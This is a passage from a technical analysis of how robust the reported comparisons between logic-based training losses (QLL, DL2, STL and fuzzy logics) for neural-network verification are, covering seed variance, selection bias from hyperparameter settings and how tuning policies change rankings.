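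This calculation assumes that results from different seeds roughly follow a bell curve, and DL2's evidently do not. Its five shares average 10.4%, so they total 52 points. Their standard deviation of 21.6 is close to the largest possible for five non-negative numbers with that average (23.3), so one network must be near 49% and the other four must total about 3 points. For example, 49, 1, 1, 1 and 0 give 10.4 ± 21.6. This is inferred from the summary figures because the paper does not print results for individual seeds. Rerunning the team's released code could confirm it.

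DL2's average is therefore not representative of any of its networks. Four of its five training runs failed almost completely, and the fifth produced a network slightly better than the QLL average. By the same arithmetic, every QLL network reached at least 4.5%, so all five did better than the four weak DL2 networks.

The gap may be much smaller for an engineer who can train five networks and keep the one with the most proofs. DL2's best is about 49%. Given its average and standard deviation, QLL's best must be at least 56% and could be as high as 87%.

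A rank test avoids the bell-curve assumption by using only the order of the ten results. Its p-value is the probability of an ordering at least this lopsided if the two logics were equally good. That probability is about 0.03 if three QLL networks exceeded 49% and about 0.10 if only one did, and the published figures are consistent with either. Undecided queries weaken the evidence further, because counting all of DL2's as verified would reduce QLL's lead to 9.2 points, less than one standard error.

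The runs may not be independent either. On Not-Both, the baseline, Gödel logic and Łukasiewicz logic have identical prediction accuracy (83.8 ± 4.7%) and identical verified and undecided shares. Separate random runs would be unlikely to match like this. Probably each seed gave every recipe the same starting weights and order of training data, and these two logic losses did not affect the trained weights in this experiment.

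If the QLL and DL2 networks were trained with the same five seeds, it is better to compare the two networks from each seed and analyze the five differences. The standard error of the mean difference could be anywhere from under 1 to 20 points, depending on whether the two logics do well on the same seeds. The published averages do not show whether they do.

The paper's other comparisons range from clear differences to ones that chance could explain. The figures in the table are calculated as if the runs were independent. To be significant, a difference must exceed a threshold of between 2.3 and 2.8 standard errors, depending on how unequal the two spreads are.

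| Property and data | Comparison | Lead (points) | Standard error | Lead ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classification robustness, MNIST | QLL over DL2 | 69.2 | 6.2 | 11.1 |
| Clothing/Footwear (p = 5) | QLL over DL2 | 56.2 | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| Classification robustness, Fashion-MNIST | QLL over DL2 | 23.2 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Classification robustness, MNIST | QLL over DL2 | 35.6 | 14.2 | 2.5 |
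| Exactly-One, dice | QLL over DL2 | 11.5 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Exactly-One, dice | QLL over STL | 4.1 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| Not-Both, dice | DL2 over baseline | 1.1 | 9.0 | 0.1 |

QLL's lead over DL2 on Exactly-One falls just short, because DL2's results vary so little that nearly all the uncertainty comes from QLL's five networks. On Fashion-MNIST, QLL's lead is smaller than on MNIST but much better supported, since DL2 scored 0% with every seed and QLL's spread is only 9.6 points.

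The Maynooth study mentions no repeated training runs, so it probably compares DL2 and fuzzy logic using one network each. In the QLL paper, DL2's standard deviation on the same type of property is 10.3 points. If training in the Maynooth study varied as much, the difference between two single networks would have a standard error of about 14.6 points. DL2's 9.2-point lead at ε = 0.4 would then be weak evidence of a difference between the two logics, even though the choice of images cannot explain it. The 76.2-point gain over the baseline at ε = 0.2 is far too large to come from such variation.

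### More images or more seeds?

Averaging over seeds does not remove the error from the choice of images, because every network faces the same ones. For QLL on MNIST classification robustness, training variation gives the average a standard error of 10.4 points. If the subset has 100 pictures, as the rounding of the results suggests, the choice of pictures adds at most about 5.0. Together they come to

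√(10.4² + 5.0²) ≈ 11.5 points

Checking 200 pictures instead of 100 would lower this to about 11.0. Training ten networks instead of five would lower it to about 8.9 with the same number of verifier queries, but would require five more training runs.

Five seeds are enough to detect differences of 50 points but not to rank two similar logics. If two logics truly differ by 10 points and each has a standard deviation of 22, similar to those for QLL and DL2 here, a study would need about 76 networks per logic to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

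### QLL's hardness settings

For Clothing/Footwear, Flinkow and colleagues tried four values of p, a parameter they call hardness, in QLL's smooth "and" and "or". DL2 has no such parameter, so it had one configuration. That configuration reached 31.0 ± 19.0% verified with 86.9% prediction accuracy.

| QLL setting | Prediction accuracy | Verified | Lead over DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 84.4% | 97.4 ± 2.5% | 66.4 points |
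| p = 2 | 84.9% | 90.4 ± 12.6% | 59.4 points |
| p = 5 | 85.2% | 87.2 ± 12.3% | 56.2 points |
| p = 10 | 85.3% | 88.0 ± 11.4% | 57.0 points |

The paper's introduction reports the highest result, 97.4%, while its main results table uses p = 5, which gave the lowest. QLL's lead varies by about ten points depending on the setting but is always at least 56 points.

If four settings are equally good and their results are independent, the best of the four averages will typically exceed the true value by about one standard error, just by chance. For QLL, one standard error is roughly 5.5 points at the three higher settings. The best setting, p = 1, is 6.7 points above the average of all four, so it may not really be better than the others.

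DL2 would also have scored higher with more attempts. Its standard error is 8.5 points, so the best of four equivalent configurations would reach about 40%, still 47 points below QLL's worst setting. STL was tested with four settings of a similar parameter and never scored above 28.4%.

The choice of setting matters much more when two logics are close. On Not-Both at ε = 4/255, it decides which one ranks first:

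| Parameter | STL verified | QLL verified | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.4 ± 18.9% | 77.9 ± 3.9% | STL by 4.5 points |
| 2 | 73.8 ± 16.8% | 82.9 ± 7.2% | QLL by 9.1 points |
| 5 | 73.5 ± 19.0% | 69.7 ± 17.4% | STL by 3.8 points |
| 10 | 71.5 ± 19.4% | 72.1 ± 11.9% | QLL by 0.6 points |

QLL averages 75.7% over the four settings and STL averages 75.3%. Their best settings reach 82.9% and 82.4%. Even QLL's 9.1-point lead at p = 2 is only 1.1 standard errors, so none of the differences in this table is evidence for either logic. Someone could still report an 11.4-point lead for QLL by comparing it at p = 2 with STL at 10. The parameters belong to different formulas, so comparing the logics at equal values is not necessarily fairer than comparing them at different ones.

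For the other properties, the paper gives results for QLL and STL only at p = 5. The MNIST classification robustness result is therefore not the best of several published results, although a different p might have raised or lowered it.

Researchers can remove the bias that comes from picking the best setting by choosing it on one set of images and seeds and reporting its performance on others. An easier option is to publish the results for every setting, as Flinkow and colleagues do in the appendix for these two properties, and to give the range of results in the introduction.

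### Identical settings for every logic

Each comparison in the QLL experiments uses the same learning rate, number of training epochs, attack and balance between the two losses for every logic. Flinkow and colleagues state that they did not tune these settings separately for each logic. This policy needs little computing time, gives no logic the benefit of a longer search, and makes it easier to attribute a difference to the logic itself.

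The weighting rule keeps the penalty's gradient at half the size of the prediction loss's gradient. This removes one source of unfairness between logics, because the scale of a penalty doesn't affect training. If a logic's penalty is multiplied by ten, its gradient becomes ten times as large, and the rule cuts its weight to a tenth.

On Clothing/Footwear, however, the QLL networks' prediction accuracy is 1.6 to 2.5 points lower than that of the DL2 networks. Training with QLL may trade more accuracy for robustness at this balance, and a larger weight might move DL2 in the same direction. The paper does not test this. A larger weight alone could narrow the 56-point gap but seems unlikely to close it.

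The difference may also depend on who chooses the common setting. A team that develops a new logic has more experience with the settings that work for that logic, even if the team runs no formal search.

### Tuning each logic separately

In their 2023 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues instead tuned the weight on the logic loss separately for each logic. They trained networks with 15 values from 0 to 10 and kept the value that gave the best combination of prediction and constraint accuracy. They warn that a poor weight can make a logic that should perform badly beat one that should perform well.

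Their results support this policy. On CIFAR-10, the selected weight was 0.4 for DL2 and 25 times larger, at 10, for one of the fuzzy logics. Any single weight would have been far from the best for at least one of the two. But these weights multiply the raw penalties, so part of this gap comes from differences in scale that the later gradient rule would remove.

Tuning also lets chance affect the results. For each weight, the team took the best of the last ten training epochs, so a logic's published result is the best of about 150 candidates, while the baseline's is the best of ten. The team does not mention using a separate set of images to make these choices. Two of the selected weights, 1.2 and 1.6, are not among the 15 listed values, so at least some logics apparently received a finer search. Since accuracy did not rise or fall steadily with the weight, a coarse search could easily miss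 a good value. The team judged the whole procedure too resource-intensive for real applications.

A year later the group replaced the search with GradNorm, which adjusts the weights during training to keep the losses balanced. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan explain in *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models* (2024) that they wanted to let each logic perform at its best. Both comparisons include a property of traffic-sign classifiers that requires the total probability of a group of related signs, such as all speed limits, to be either very high or very low. The measure is constraint accuracy, which involves no proofs.

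| Logic | 2023, searched weights | 2024, GradNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 78.4% | 74.5% |
| Reichenbach | 77.6% | 79.8% |
| DL2 | 77.3% | 84.1% |
| Yager | 76.5% | 90.1% |
| Gödel | 74.2% | 99.4% |

The 2024 ranking of the five logics is the exact reverse of the 2023 ranking. The weighting method could explain the reversal, but so could other differences between the setups. The 2024 training also used counterexamples found by PGD, and its baseline predicted only 56.7% of signs correctly, compared with 89.9% in 2023. Different seeds could also reorder the 2023 results, which are within about four points of one another. Still, the two comparisons, read separately, would lead to opposite conclusions about Gödel logic.

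### How tuning changed the rankings in certified training

*CTBENCH* (2024) ran a larger test in certified training, retraining existing methods with consistent schedules and tuning old ones as carefully as new ones. Almost all the methods beat their published results, and the claimed advantage of the recent methods over the older ones dropped significantly.

Kaulen and colleagues found that even this comparison depended on the tuning objective. *CTBENCH* selected one configuration per method, often accepting lower accuracy on ordinary images to raise certified accuracy (the share of images with a proof). Kaulen and colleagues instead ran 300 trials per method on each benchmark and compared Pareto fronts. A configuration is on a method's Pareto front if no other configuration improves one kind of accuracy without lowering the other.

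Older methods improved substantially. For example, CROWN-IBP, from 2020, gained nearly six points of ordinary accuracy over its best published result on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. At ε = 8/255, all four methods in the main comparison, even the oldest, contributed to the combined front, and they differed only modestly. No method was best in every case. At the smaller values of ε, one recent method did best when ordinary accuracy mattered most, and another did best when proofs mattered most.

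In the Clothing/Footwear results, DL2 remains on the Pareto front because every QLL setting has lower prediction accuracy, even though QLL has about three times as many proofs. The QLL setting in the main table, p = 5, is not on the front, since p = 10 has slightly higher averages on both measures. That difference is well within the variation between seeds, so a front drawn from averages of five networks can't reliably separate settings this close.

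In their main study, Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images, which they describe as common practice in the field. When they tuned on a fifth of the training images instead, the fronts on the test images were always strictly worse. Some of that drop could come from having fewer images left for training, but they conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. The QLL paper also uses results on test images to choose the best configuration, but choosing among only four settings can inflate the results much less than choosing among 300 trials.

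These findings make it plausible that DL2 and STL would do better with settings tuned for them than they do in the QLL paper. The improvements in certified training were mostly a few points, so they do not suggest that tuning would erase QLL's largest leads, but it could more easily reverse the close comparisons.

Giving every logic the same number of trials would combine the advantages of both policies. The main obstacle is verification time. With 15 weights for every recipe, verifying all the networks in the QLL experiments would take roughly 130 days on the same computer, instead of nearly nine. Attacking the networks during the search and verifying only the selected ones would avoid most of that time, provided the attack is the same for every logic. An attack that used DL2's own gradients would find no violations of strong classification robustness on MNIST, so it would give no basis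 for choosing a weight.
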